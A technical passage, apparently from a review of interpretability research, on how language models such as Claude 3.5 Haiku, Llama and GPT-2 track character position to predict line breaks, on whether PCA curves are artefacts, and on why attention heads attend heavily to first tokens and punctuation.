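For the patching test, the researchers returned to the "aluminum" prompt, in which 8 characters remain and the word needs 10. They replaced the average state for 8 characters remaining with the average state for a different number. By changing that number, they could control whether Haiku predicted a newline, even though the text, character count and line width stayed the same.

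This test separates distance from position better than the earlier patch of the character count, which also changed the apparent number of tokens since the newline. A state with 8 characters remaining can come from a count of 12 on a 20-character line or 132 on a 140-character line, so averaging over many widths removes much of the information about how many tokens the line has. However, a newline usually comes next when only two characters remain, so the average state for two may also contain an early prediction of the newline, which would confound the test.

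### Does the next word fit?

In the attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt, the feature that most influences the prediction is a late one that is active when the next word would make the line too long. Gurnee and colleagues call it a break predictor. Its two largest inputs are a feature for predicting "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Haiku also has break suppressors, which make a newline less likely when the next word only just fits. In the Gettysburg example, we expect a break predictor to be active at "our" and a suppressor at "this", where the next word, "continent,", exactly fills the line.

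To see how Haiku could combine the two numbers, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its hidden states about 90% of the way through the layers. They computed one average for each number of characters remaining, i, and one for each length of the next token, j, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If a hidden state contains the sum of one vector from each set, a single direction can read i with a positive sign and j with a negative sign:

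```
i − j ≥ 0      the word fits
i − j < 0      the line breaks
```

A plane separates the combinations of remaining characters and word length that fit on the line from those that don't. The separation would fail if both numbers increased along the same direction, because the hidden state would then contain only their sum. Six characters remaining with an eight-character word and eight remaining with a six-character word both give 14, but the line breaks only in the first case. Haiku could avoid that problem by storing the numbers along one line with opposite signs, but later layers could then read only the difference, whereas perpendicular subspaces keep both numbers available.

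Gurnee and colleagues took the plane from these averages and used it to predict newlines in real text. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random token followed by a newline scored higher than a random token not followed by one 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from using only three dimensions, and others from Haiku predicting the wrong next word. The researchers don't report how well the number of characters remaining predicts newlines by itself. It should do much better than chance, since newlines usually come when little room is left. The 0.91 therefore doesn't show how much the word length adds. It also doesn't show that Haiku's later layers use this plane. The evidence that they do comes mainly from the features in the attribution graph.

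### Uncertain words, long words and uneven lines

A model is rarely certain of the next word. Suppose after "ago our" it gives "fathers" a probability of 60%, "ancestors" 20% and "kin" 20%. If the line has room for only six more characters, only "kin" fits. An ideal predictor would move the probability of the other two words to the newline, giving it 80%. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a mechanism by comparing Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The two distributions were quite different, so Haiku doesn't seem to make this simple transfer. But removing the newlines also changes the kind of text Haiku seems to be reading, which could itself alter the predictions.

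Some break predictors and suppressors change the probability of a newline and also make long tokens less likely in general. This is useful if Haiku has predicted the wrong word, because whatever comes next on the line must still be short enough to fit.

Words that span several tokens are harder to explain. After "this", 11 characters remain, and "continent" needs only 10. If the line width were 39 instead of 40, the word would still fit but its comma would not, so the line would have to break before "continent". A comparison based on the next token's length would not predict this break. Haiku looks further ahead in at least one case. Its tokenizer has markers of zero width, such as one that capitalizes the following word, and break predictors sometimes respond to a marker when the word after it is too long. Gurnee and colleagues did not find the general mechanism, and they think the plane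 is only part of the explanation.

When lines are uneven, the latest newline can also give the wrong line width. The first line of the address has only 34 characters, so its newline represents a length of 34. At "this" in the second line, the count is 29. A boundary head that relied only on the latest newline would respond as if five characters remained, and Haiku would break the line before "continent,". The correct width is 40, so "continent," and the space before it fit exactly. Haiku must therefore use several earlier lines, but how it does so is still unknown. Researchers also haven't studied how it allows for errors in its own count.

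After a line ends, its unused space also helps predict the next word. The first line stopped six characters short of the limit, so the next word must have at least six letters, because a shorter word and the space before it would have fitted. Haiku has features at the newline that track how many characters the finished line left unused. These can help it predict "fathers" rather than a shorter word at the start of the second line. The fourth line left three characters unused, so the next word must have at least three letters, and "men" has exactly three.

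### Illusions from two inserted characters

If the model uses newlines to tell where a line begins, another token that resembles a starting point might interfere with the measurement. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a token by examining the important counting heads on a wide range of text. Some heads that normally attend from a newline to the previous newline attended instead to "@@", which marks sections in records of code changes.

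When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line lengths, these heads divided their attention between the marker and the previous newline, and the probability of a newline fell from 0.79 by enough to disrupt the prediction. The boundary heads may explain the drop. If a head measures a 48-character line from an "@@" in the middle, the newline may encode a width of about 24. A count of 42 would then be too far past that width to match it, so the boundary heads would probably attend less to that newline.

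Inserting any odd string might have had a similar effect, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places, half of which repeated one character. Most strings lowered the probability of a newline moderately, but it usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters were no more disruptive than other pairs. The few strings that had large effects were mostly delimiters or fragments of code, such as ">>", "}}", "||" and "@@". Strings that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to reduce its probability more.

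This correlation would fit if Haiku has learned several cues for where a count begins and applies some of them in the wrong setting. But a code symbol could also make wrapped prose look like source code, where lines follow different rules. Inserting "@@" while forcing the affected heads to keep their original attention, then checking whether the newline's probability recovers, could distinguish the two explanations. Gurnee and colleagues do not report such a test.

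A second experiment gives more direct evidence of a restarted count. The researchers asked Haiku in a multiple-choice question which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserting "@@" into one of them could change the answer. The effect depended on how much text followed the marker, not on the order of the choices. Suppose one text has 30 characters and the other has 25. Haiku would tend to judge the first text shorter if only 10 characters followed an "@@" in it, but would choose the second if 28 did. A count that starts at the marker would explain this pattern, while a general impression that the text is code would not.

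## Do other models count the same way, and could the curves be artefacts?

The detailed account of character counting comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights aren't public. Researchers have since looked for the same count in open models, where anyone can repeat the measurements. Most of those models track how far along a line the current token is. But much of the evidence concerns the shape of averaged hidden states, and PCA can produce similar shapes from data with no special structure.

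### Newline prediction in open models

T-Tech took 1,000 web documents without newlines and wrapped them at 150 characters, keeping only documents that filled at least ten lines. A model was correct if its top prediction at the end of a line was any token containing a newline, since some tokenizers merge newlines with spaces or other characters.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variance of averages in top three PCA directions |
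|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 0.74 | 3 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% across sizes | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |

The smallest Gemma 2 model still reached 71%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-2 XL has over three times as many parameters as Pythia 410M but found only 20% of the line breaks.

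Even smaller models learn something about wrapped text. In 2023, Eric Michaud and others grouped a 70-million-parameter Pythia model's predictions by their gradients, which describe how training on each prediction would change the weights. Gurnee and colleagues point out that newlines in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 groups. This suggests that predicting these newlines is a distinct skill in the model, but not that the model counts characters the way Haiku does.

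T-Tech acknowledges that its probes are correlational, and a count that a probe can read doesn't guarantee that the model predicts line breaks well. Pythia 160M has a slightly higher R² than Pythia 410M but finds about half as many line breaks. Conversely, the best probe for Gemma 3 4B explains only half the variance, although every Gemma 3 model that T-Tech tested found at least 64% of the breaks.

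The probes also don't show that these models measure characters rather than tokens. By the rough calculation used earlier for Haiku, the number of tokens since the newline would explain about 94% of the variance in character counts up to 150. None of T-Tech's probes explained that much. And because every line had the same width, the character count and the characters remaining always added up to 150, so a probe that predicts one predicts the other equally well. Haiku computes the characters remaining about a third of the way through its layers, and a probe at layer 11 of Gemma 2 could be reading a similar quantity.

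Haiku's count is already readable in the first two layers, whereas T-Tech's best layer always came later. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because Haiku's count also keeps getting sharper after those layers. Small differences in R² mean little anyway. For layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, T-Tech reports 0.79, while Todd and colleagues, using the same width but only counts from 20 to 150, report 0.86. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) examined the same model a month before T-Tech, but its text breaks off before giving a result.

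### Why GPT-2 does so badly

T-Tech suspects that training data explains the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages, while Pythia's training set, the Pile, also contains source code, emails and court opinions, which often have lines of fixed width. This is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too. GPT-2 uses learned position embeddings, while Pythia uses RoPE, and RoPE may make it easier for a head in an early layer to detect how many tokens ago the last newline was. Training one architecture on two sets of texts, with and without wrapped lines, would test whether the data is responsible.

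The tokenizer is a less likely cause. GPT-2 and Pythia both have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens and split ordinary prose in similar ways. T-Tech's scoring rule also doesn't penalize a model when its newline token also contains other characters.

The choice of line width may matter more. Emails and code usually wrap at 70 or 80 characters, so lines of 150 are unusual. Todd and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on widths up to 300 and found that its line breaks missed the target by 13.5 characters on average. The error was larger on wider lines, and reached 32.9 characters when the model had seen only one to three earlier lines. GPT-2 might do much better at 70 characters than at 150. No one has published a test of the other families across the widths Haiku handles.

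### A sharper helix and better line breaks

The strongest evidence from an open model is causal. Deleting the directions described earlier from Llama 3.1 8B made its line breaks less accurate at every width that Todd and colleagues tested, so these directions matter at other widths as well as at 150 characters.

They then tested whether a cleaner count would improve the model by training small additions to Llama's weights in two ways. They trained one version on correct newlines in the usual way. They trained the other only to bring its layer 5 hidden states closer to an ideal helix, with no feedback on its predictions.

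| Model | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) | Average line-break error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on newlines | 0.73 | 4.6 characters |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 characters |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, which supports the claim that Llama uses the count to break lines. But the model trained on newlines did better still, and its helix hardly changed. When the researchers copied just the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must come from other changes that training made. These results give little reason to think that Llama needs a neat helix.

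Llama 3.1 70B may also compare a count with a target, as Haiku does. Dunefsky and colleagues found a group of components in Llama that compares the current position with a goal length and estimates how much is left. The model uses these components to write a sentence with a fixed number of words, end a DNA sequence at the right codon and format text tables. Their geometry matches what researchers had found in a frontier model on another task. In Llama, the target is a number of tokens, so the comparison seems more general than line wrapping.

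### Why crowded positions produce ripples

Haiku's count curve twists through about six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this twisting naturally results from fitting many positions into few dimensions.

Suppose we want to place 150 points around a circle so that each is similar to its close neighbours and has zero similarity to all the others. With 150 dimensions this is easy. With five, the best least-squares approximation keeps the five strongest components of the similarity pattern. For evenly spaced points on a circle, these are a constant and the two slowest pairs of sine and cosine waves. If all five have equal weight, the vector for the point at angle x is

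```
v(x) = ( 1, √2 cos x, √2 sin x, √2 cos 2x, √2 sin 2x ) / √5

v(x) · v(y) = ( 1 + 2 cos(x − y) + 2 cos 2(x − y) ) / 5
```

All the vectors have length 1, so the dot product is their cosine similarity.

| Angle between points | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.48 |
| 72° | 0.00 |
| 90° | −0.20 |
| 104° | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0.00 |
| 180° | +0.20 |

The target similarity was zero for all distant points, but a handful of waves can't add up to one narrow peak that is zero everywhere else. The similarity falls below zero and then rises again, so opposite points are more alike than points a quarter-turn apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a term from signal processing. The same five-dimensional loop looks wavy when projected into three dimensions.

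A broader peak reduces the ringing. If the slower pair of waves has a weight of 0.8 and the faster pair 0.4, relative to 1 for the constant, the similarity beyond the main peak stays within 0.06 of zero. But points 45° apart now have a similarity of 0.63, which makes them harder to tell apart.

Haiku's counts follow this pattern. A probe for a given character count responds most strongly near that count, less at counts somewhat further away, and slightly more again at counts beyond those. This ringing also appears in the similarities among the average hidden states and among the directions of the sparse features.

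Ripples can form without starting from sines and cosines. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the rest. The points settled into a rippled loop, and a narrower zone of attraction produced more ringing. Gurnee and colleagues call rippled curves optimal, which is true for the goals built into these toy models. Whether Haiku's training optimises for the same goals is an open question.

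### Distance along the curve

Because of the ringing, the straight-line distance between two hidden states is a poor guide to how far apart their counts are. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose measuring along the curve instead. Their main assumption is that, for nearby values z and z′ of a quantity, similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

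```
cosine similarity = g(d²),   with g′(0) < 0
length along the curve = √(−2 g′(0)) × length in the original quantity
```

They prove that the second line follows from the first if the correspondence between values and representations is also one-to-one and continuous. The function g is almost unconstrained at larger distances.

In the five-dimensional circle, the similarity between points a small angle d apart is about 1 − d², with d in radians, so distance along the curve is √2 times the angle. Points 90° apart are 2.2 units apart along the curve, and points 180° apart are 4.4 units apart. The straight-line distances are 1.55 and 1.26, so the pair that should be farther apart is closer.

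Modell and colleagues tested the idea on colours, dates and years. In GPT-2 small, the years 1900 to 1999 lay along the curve in almost exactly their true order, with a rank correlation of over 0.99. Haiku's character counts probably don't satisfy the assumption exactly, because the curve separates low counts more clearly than high ones. The counts would still be in the correct order along the curve, but equal lengths along it would not always represent equal numbers of characters.

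### Curves that come from the statistics of text

A theory from 2026 explains similar curves without any appeal to limited space. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words occur near each other. For two months, this depends mainly on the time between them, so March and April are related in about the same way as August and September. The researchers prove that a simple word-embedding model trained on such statistics represents the months with sines and cosines. If the association decays exponentially with distance, the wave with wavenumber kₙ has amplitude

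```
aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ² kₙ²) )        (σ = how slowly the association decays)
```

Slow waves therefore get the largest amplitudes. The slowest sine and cosine arrange the months in a circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve. Both predictions closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of large language models.

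The circle of months also persists in the word embeddings after the researchers delete every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are seasonal too, and their associations with the months are enough to put the months in order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives a sphere for the positions of celestial objects, a shape researchers had already found in language models.

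This theory applies less clearly to character counts. No word in the text means "42 characters since the newline", so the model has to compute the count before it can represent it. The symmetry is also imperfect because the start of a line is a special point. The theory makes rippled curves unsurprising for any quantity whose associations change gradually with its value, but its proofs concern word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues did not test it on line position.

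### PCA finds waves in smooth data

Neuroscientists ran into a similar problem before researchers saw these curves in language models. When signals change smoothly over time or space, PCA tends to return waves, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn called these waves phantom oscillations, and *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses his study.

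*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Imagine many neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each shifted by a small time τᵢ and scaled by aᵢ:

```
yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)
```

PCA can return z and its slope z′ as two separate components. The slope of a bell curve is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it looks like one cycle of a wave, even though each neuron's activity rose and fell only once.

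Random walks produce the same effect. The principal components of Brownian motion are Fourier modes (sine and cosine waves), a result that *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) calls well known. Plotting one against another gives looping figures called Lissajous curves. The paper relies on a turning point in its own PCA plots only because a separate measurement of the model's loss agreed with it. In physics, *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) connects PCA to Fourier modes in systems that look the same at every location.

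For a random walk of N steps in a space with very many dimensions, after subtracting the average position, the components are

```
component n at step t  ∝  (1/n) cos(nπt / N)
share of variance      =  6 / (π² n²)
```

In a high-dimensional random walk, the top three principal components hold 83% of the variance and the top six hold 91%, even though each step is independent of the one before. Haiku's average states have 95% of their variance in six directions, and all of T-Tech's models except GPT-2 have at least 94% in three. These shares are higher, but a sequence that changes more smoothly than a random walk would also produce higher shares. Having most of the variance in a few directions is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a special structure for counting.

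Component n is a wave that completes n/2 cycles over the whole walk, however long the walk is. The periods that PCA finds therefore depend on the length of data the researcher chose to analyse.

### The period of 155 characters

T-Tech plotted each average state in the plane of the top two PCA directions and measured its angle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angle increased almost steadily with the character count. A straight-line fit had an R² of 0.98 and gave a period of 154.7 characters per full turn. The fitted periods for Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B were 154.2 and 155.1 characters. T-Tech notes that these values match the 150-character lines.

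The match is less informative than it appears, because the same fit to the idealized random walk above, with N = 150, also gives an R² of 0.98 and a period of about 184. Halving N to 75 halves the period to about 92. Any smooth sequence analysed over 150 positions is likely to produce a period of roughly this size. GPT-2, which rarely predicts the line breaks, has a fitted period of 177.

In Llama, 99% of the steps from one count to the next turn in the same direction, compared with 58% in GPT-2, so Llama's curve is far smoother. This consistency doesn't settle whether the curve is an artefact, because the angle of the idealized random walk never reverses either.

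Todd and colleagues describe Llama's curve as a helix because two components rotate and a third rises almost steadily. A random walk has a similar combination, since its first component changes steadily from one end to the other while the next two go up and down. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which had to rule out phantom oscillations in its own results, gives a better criterion. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more variance, whereas an evenly spaced circle would give a sine and a cosine with the same frequency and equal variance.

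The curves are real, since the average states do lie where the plots put them. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the waves come from the same mathematics, because the PCA of a similarity pattern that depends only on distance gives waves. The objection is to inferring a mechanism from the curves, such as concluding from a helix with a period of 155 characters that Llama has something that rotates once per 155 characters.

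### Evidence that doesn't depend on the plots

The ringing in Haiku is harder to explain as an artefact than the helix. Gurnee and colleagues measured it in the similarities between vectors, which don't require a PCA plot. In a centred random walk, similarity becomes negative at larger distances and stays negative, whereas in Haiku it becomes positive again. This supports the claim that Haiku's curve bends back on itself, although it doesn't show that the bending helps the model.

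The boundary heads provide stronger evidence. One head's weights align character counts with line widths at a consistent offset, while those of a random head in the same layer do not. Smooth data alone could make neighbouring probe directions similar, but it can't produce this difference between heads.

The interventions on Haiku don't depend on the shape either. Replacing one count with another changed whether the model broke the line, even when the directions were chosen without PCA. So the objection doesn't undermine the claim that Haiku represents line position and uses it to place newlines. For Llama, the deletion test supports a similar claim.

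Claims about continuity need separate tests. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined the circle that language models form for the days of the week. Hidden states rarely fell on the arcs between days, and small changes to the states gave little evidence that points on those arcs mean anything. The paper concludes that the circle is better described as seven separate spokes.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues seem to find the opposite in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). When they moved a hidden state gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. But a network's output changes continuously along any straight line between two hidden states, so a smooth change doesn't prove that the points in between mean anything. Character counts have 150 closely spaced values, compared with seven for days of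 the week, so the gaps between them are much smaller. Still, Gurnee and colleagues inserted only the averages for real counts, not points between them.

### Varying the line width

An experiment with several line widths could separate a count of characters from other quantities that change smoothly along a line. One could wrap the same documents at 60, 100 and 150 characters and average the hidden states at each character count, separately for each width. The PCA directions have to stay fixed across widths, so one could find them in the 150-character texts and project the averages from the other texts onto them. Running PCA again for each width would not help, because the fitted period would follow the width regardless of what the model represents.

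Consider a token 50 characters into a 100-character line, and ask which position on the 150-character curve it lands closest to.

| Quantity in the hidden state | Closest position on the 150-character curve |
|---|---|
| Characters since the newline | 50 |
| Fraction of the line completed | 75 |
| Characters remaining | 100 |

This comparison would not separate a character count from a token count, because both predict nearly the same position. Patching could then show which quantity the model uses. If we insert the average state from count 50 on a 100-character line into text with 150-character lines, the model should behave as if 100 characters remain if it uses the character count, 75 if it uses the fraction of the line completed, and 50 if it uses the number of characters remaining.

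One of Haiku's features covers the same stretch of characters at every line width, which is consistent with a count of characters rather than a fraction of the line. There is no comparable test for open models, because T-Tech used only one line width.

### Do sparse features divide the curve in a stable way?

Gurnee and colleagues found the count using sparse features, each active over one stretch of the line. If another dictionary divided the line differently, those stretches would reflect the dictionary more than the model.

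Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. It can *capture* the curve with a small group of features that are all active along its whole length and act as coordinates. It can *shatter* the curve, with each feature covering its own section. *Dilution* falls between these, with many redundant features responding to overlapping and inconsistent parts of the curve. They tested this on artificial data made by adding up known shapes in 128 dimensions, using a dictionary of 512 features. Capture worked best when about four features could be active at once. When fewer could be active, unrelated groups of features shared each shape, and when more could, dilution occurred. In real language models, they found mostly dilution.

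They also argue that curves can explain why two training runs often produce different features. Several ways of dividing a curve into features may reconstruct it equally well, so each run may learn a different one. Changing a single feature is therefore a poor way to move the hidden state along the curve, because it pushes the state off the curve.

Haiku's character count seems more stable than this would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found that their features covered very similar ranges, which widened gradually towards the end of the line. The larger dictionaries split some features further by line width, but they did not simply cut the line into ever finer pieces.

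The start of the line may explain the difference. Rotating all the features on a circle by the same angle gives an equally good division, but shifting every feature on a line to the right would leave the first few characters uncovered. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this boundary holds the features in place. But their comparison varied the dictionary size on one model, and a fuller test would repeat the training with different random starting weights.

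T-Tech examined ready-made dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2, selecting the 20 features in each whose average activity varied most with the character count. Their peaks covered nearly the whole line in all three models. One Llama feature peaks at about 62 characters, and one Gemma feature at about 69. The space spanned by the selected features reproduced the average curve closely in Llama and Gemma, but less closely in GPT-2. These results show that open models have position features like Haiku's, but because T-Tech used only one dictionary per model, we can't tell whether another would give the same boundaries. Automatically generated descriptions were little help in finding the features, because the descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the connection to position.

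## Why do attention heads attend so heavily to punctuation, newlines and the first token?

Newlines help a model count characters, but heads also attend heavily to them in text with no fixed line width. Heads attend heavily to full stops and commas too, and most of all to the first token. One of the two main explanations is that these tokens are attention sinks, which receive attention that a head doesn't need to put elsewhere. The other is that they store summaries of the preceding text, which later tokens retrieve by attending to them.

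The first token can't summarise other tokens, because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. A full stop or newline can attend to everything before it, so it could be an attention sink, a summary of the preceding text, or both.

### Attention with nowhere else to go

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, considered both explanations for BERT, whose input has a separator token after each passage. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token input would get about 1/64 of it.

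BERT's separators gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other, but to summarise a passage they would have to attend to the words in it. Heads with a specific function attended to the separators when that function didn't apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to a separator. From layer 5 on, the gradients showed that a small change in attention to the separators would hardly affect the model's output. The separators could still have collected a summary in the earliest layers, but later layers seem to make little use of it.

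A large attention weight doesn't imply a large contribution, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector. Suppose a separator has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.05, while a word has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1. The separator then contributes a vector of length 0.045, and the word contributes a vector of length 0.1. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), measuring contributions in this way reduces BERT's apparent attention to its special tokens. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sink tokens have the smallest value vectors both in ordinary language models and in diffusion models, which fill in a text over several steps.

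*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed how a language model behaves when it loses its attention sink. The researchers ran Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book and let it attend only to a limited set of earlier tokens.

| Tokens available | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

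The first four tokens of a book carry little information about a sentence thousands of tokens later, and replacing them with four newlines works almost as well. Removing them does so much damage because the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1. If a sink gets 90% of the attention and ten other tokens get 1% each, removing the sink raises each of the ten to 10%. Their contribution to the hidden state becomes ten times as large, which gives later layers inputs they never received in training.

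Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them. They trained 160-million-parameter models with and without an extra token at the start of every text. The model with the extra token reached a perplexity of 18.01 with only one sink, while the standard model needed at least two of its first tokens to reach about the same level.

### Very large activations

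In many models, a sink is recognisable from its hidden state. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries of this vector are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2 7B, the largest has a magnitude of about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. These large entries always occur in the same two of the vector's 4,096 dimensions. They appear at the first token and at the first full stop or newline, and from the next layer on, attention concentrates on those two tokens.

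In GPT-2 and LLaMA2 13B, only the first token has these large entries. In LLaMA2 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2, several delimiters and words with little meaning, such as "of" and "and", have them. Sun and colleagues suggest that putting such values at delimiters does little harm because delimiters have little meaning to lose.

The researchers then changed the four large entries of LLaMA2 7B at the layer where they first appear.

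| Four large entries | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

These entries must be large for the model to work, but they don't have to vary with the text. They act as constants, so they can't store a summary of it. The test changed the first token and the delimiter together, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from changing the delimiter.

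A summary could be in the other 4,094 entries, but it would be hard for a head to use because LLaMA2, like GPT-2, rescales hidden states before each attention layer. When two entries are 2,622 and 1,547, rescaling makes a typical other entry more than 100 times smaller than it would be in an ordinary token. Sun and colleagues observed that the rescaled vector is almost zero except in those two entries. In LLaMA2 7B, this affects only the *first* full stop or newline, so later ones could still hold a summary.

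Mistral 7B provides further evidence that such a full stop is mainly a sink. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the large entries are at the first full stop when the text has no start token, but move to the start token when the text begins with one, even though the sentence before the full stop is the same. Frequency may also help determine which tokens become sinks. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that punctuation marks in the translation model NLLB-200 receive attention in proportion to how often they occur in the training text.

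### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to specific weights. GPT-2 adds a vector of trained constants b, the query bias, to every query in a head. The score then has two parts (leaving out the division by √d):

```
score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · kⱼ  +  b · kⱼ
```

The second part doesn't depend on i, so it raises or lowers the score of token j by the same amount for every query. In most heads beyond the first few layers, this part is much larger for the first position than for any other.

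The difference begins with the position embedding p₁. The first layer's MLP turns it into a signal with very large values in three of the 768 dimensions:

```
e₁ = p₁ + MLP(p₁)
```

In later layers, the key matrices convert these three large values into a key that points in nearly the same direction as b. The keys from all other positions tend to point away from b. Every query therefore gives the first position a higher score by default, and a head attends elsewhere only if the content of another token outweighs this advantage.

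Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, including prose, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, in layers 4 to 11 (counting from 1).

| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position embedding replaced with the second | 0.017 |
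| Processed signals e₁ and e₂ swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw embeddings p₁ and p₂ swapped at the same place | 0.557 |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Key weights for the three large dimensions set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random dimensions set to zero | 0.563 |

Evenly spread attention would give about 0.034, so swapping the processed signals entirely removes the preference for the first token. Swapping the raw embeddings after the MLP has little effect, because later layers respond to the processed signal. Which word comes first makes almost no difference. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on position, and the model builds it from a learned position embedding.

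Sinks must form differently in other models. Many have no query bias, and researchers have found sinks in models without position encodings and even in models without MLPs. This suggests that sinks serve some general purpose, which the GPT-2 mechanism doesn't explain. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a 2025 argument that sinks prevent over-mixing, where repeated averaging makes hidden states too similar. They also cite a 2026 proof that softmax transformers need a sink for certain tasks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) mentions another proposal, that sinks provide a stable reference point for the model's other vectors.

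Attention sinks may be less necessary in models that don't generate text from left to right. In diffusion language models, sinks move or disappear between steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that masking the strongest sinks causes only a small loss.

Sinks can also be learned parameters instead of tokens in the text. Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which every head has one extra key and value, both learned constants. It performed as well as the standard model and didn't develop the very large activations.

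### Why deleting punctuation proves little

A model might answer worse without the full stops in its input for any of three reasons. The full stops may have been attention sinks, in which case their attention now goes to other tokens and distorts the heads' outputs. They may have stored summaries that later tokens can no longer use. Or text without punctuation may simply be harder to parse. Other tests distinguish these explanations better than deleting the full stops does.

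| Test on a full stop | If it is only a sink | If the model reads a summary from it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it, or set its hidden state to zero | Harm | Harm |
| Replace its hidden state with the average for many full stops | Little change | Harm |
| Replace it with the hidden state of a full stop that follows a different sentence | Little change | The answer shifts towards the other sentence |

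In the last two tests, the replacement should attract about as much attention as the original, so the head still has its sink and only the information about the preceding text changes.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used the least informative of these tests. They deleted all punctuation from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and from BABILong, a benchmark that scatters the relevant facts through about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

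| Model | MMLU | Without punctuation | BABILong | Without punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 37.3% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 38.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 33.3% |

The losses are small on MMLU and larger on the long texts. Summaries might matter more over long distances, but sentence boundaries also matter more when a reader has to pick a few facts out of unrelated text. In another version, GPT-4o deleted only punctuation and common words that seemed unnecessary for the meaning, and accuracy still fell. This makes lost meaning a less likely cause, but it doesn't show whether sinks or summaries explain the drop.

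In their other, more relevant experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's hidden states. Punctuation and determiners such as "the" allowed the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. So punctuation does hold information about earlier text, which a pure sink would not. However, the experiment doesn't show that the original model uses this information. It also doesn't support the idea that models store summaries specifically at boundaries, since "the" doesn't end a clause or sentence.

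### Sentiment stored at commas

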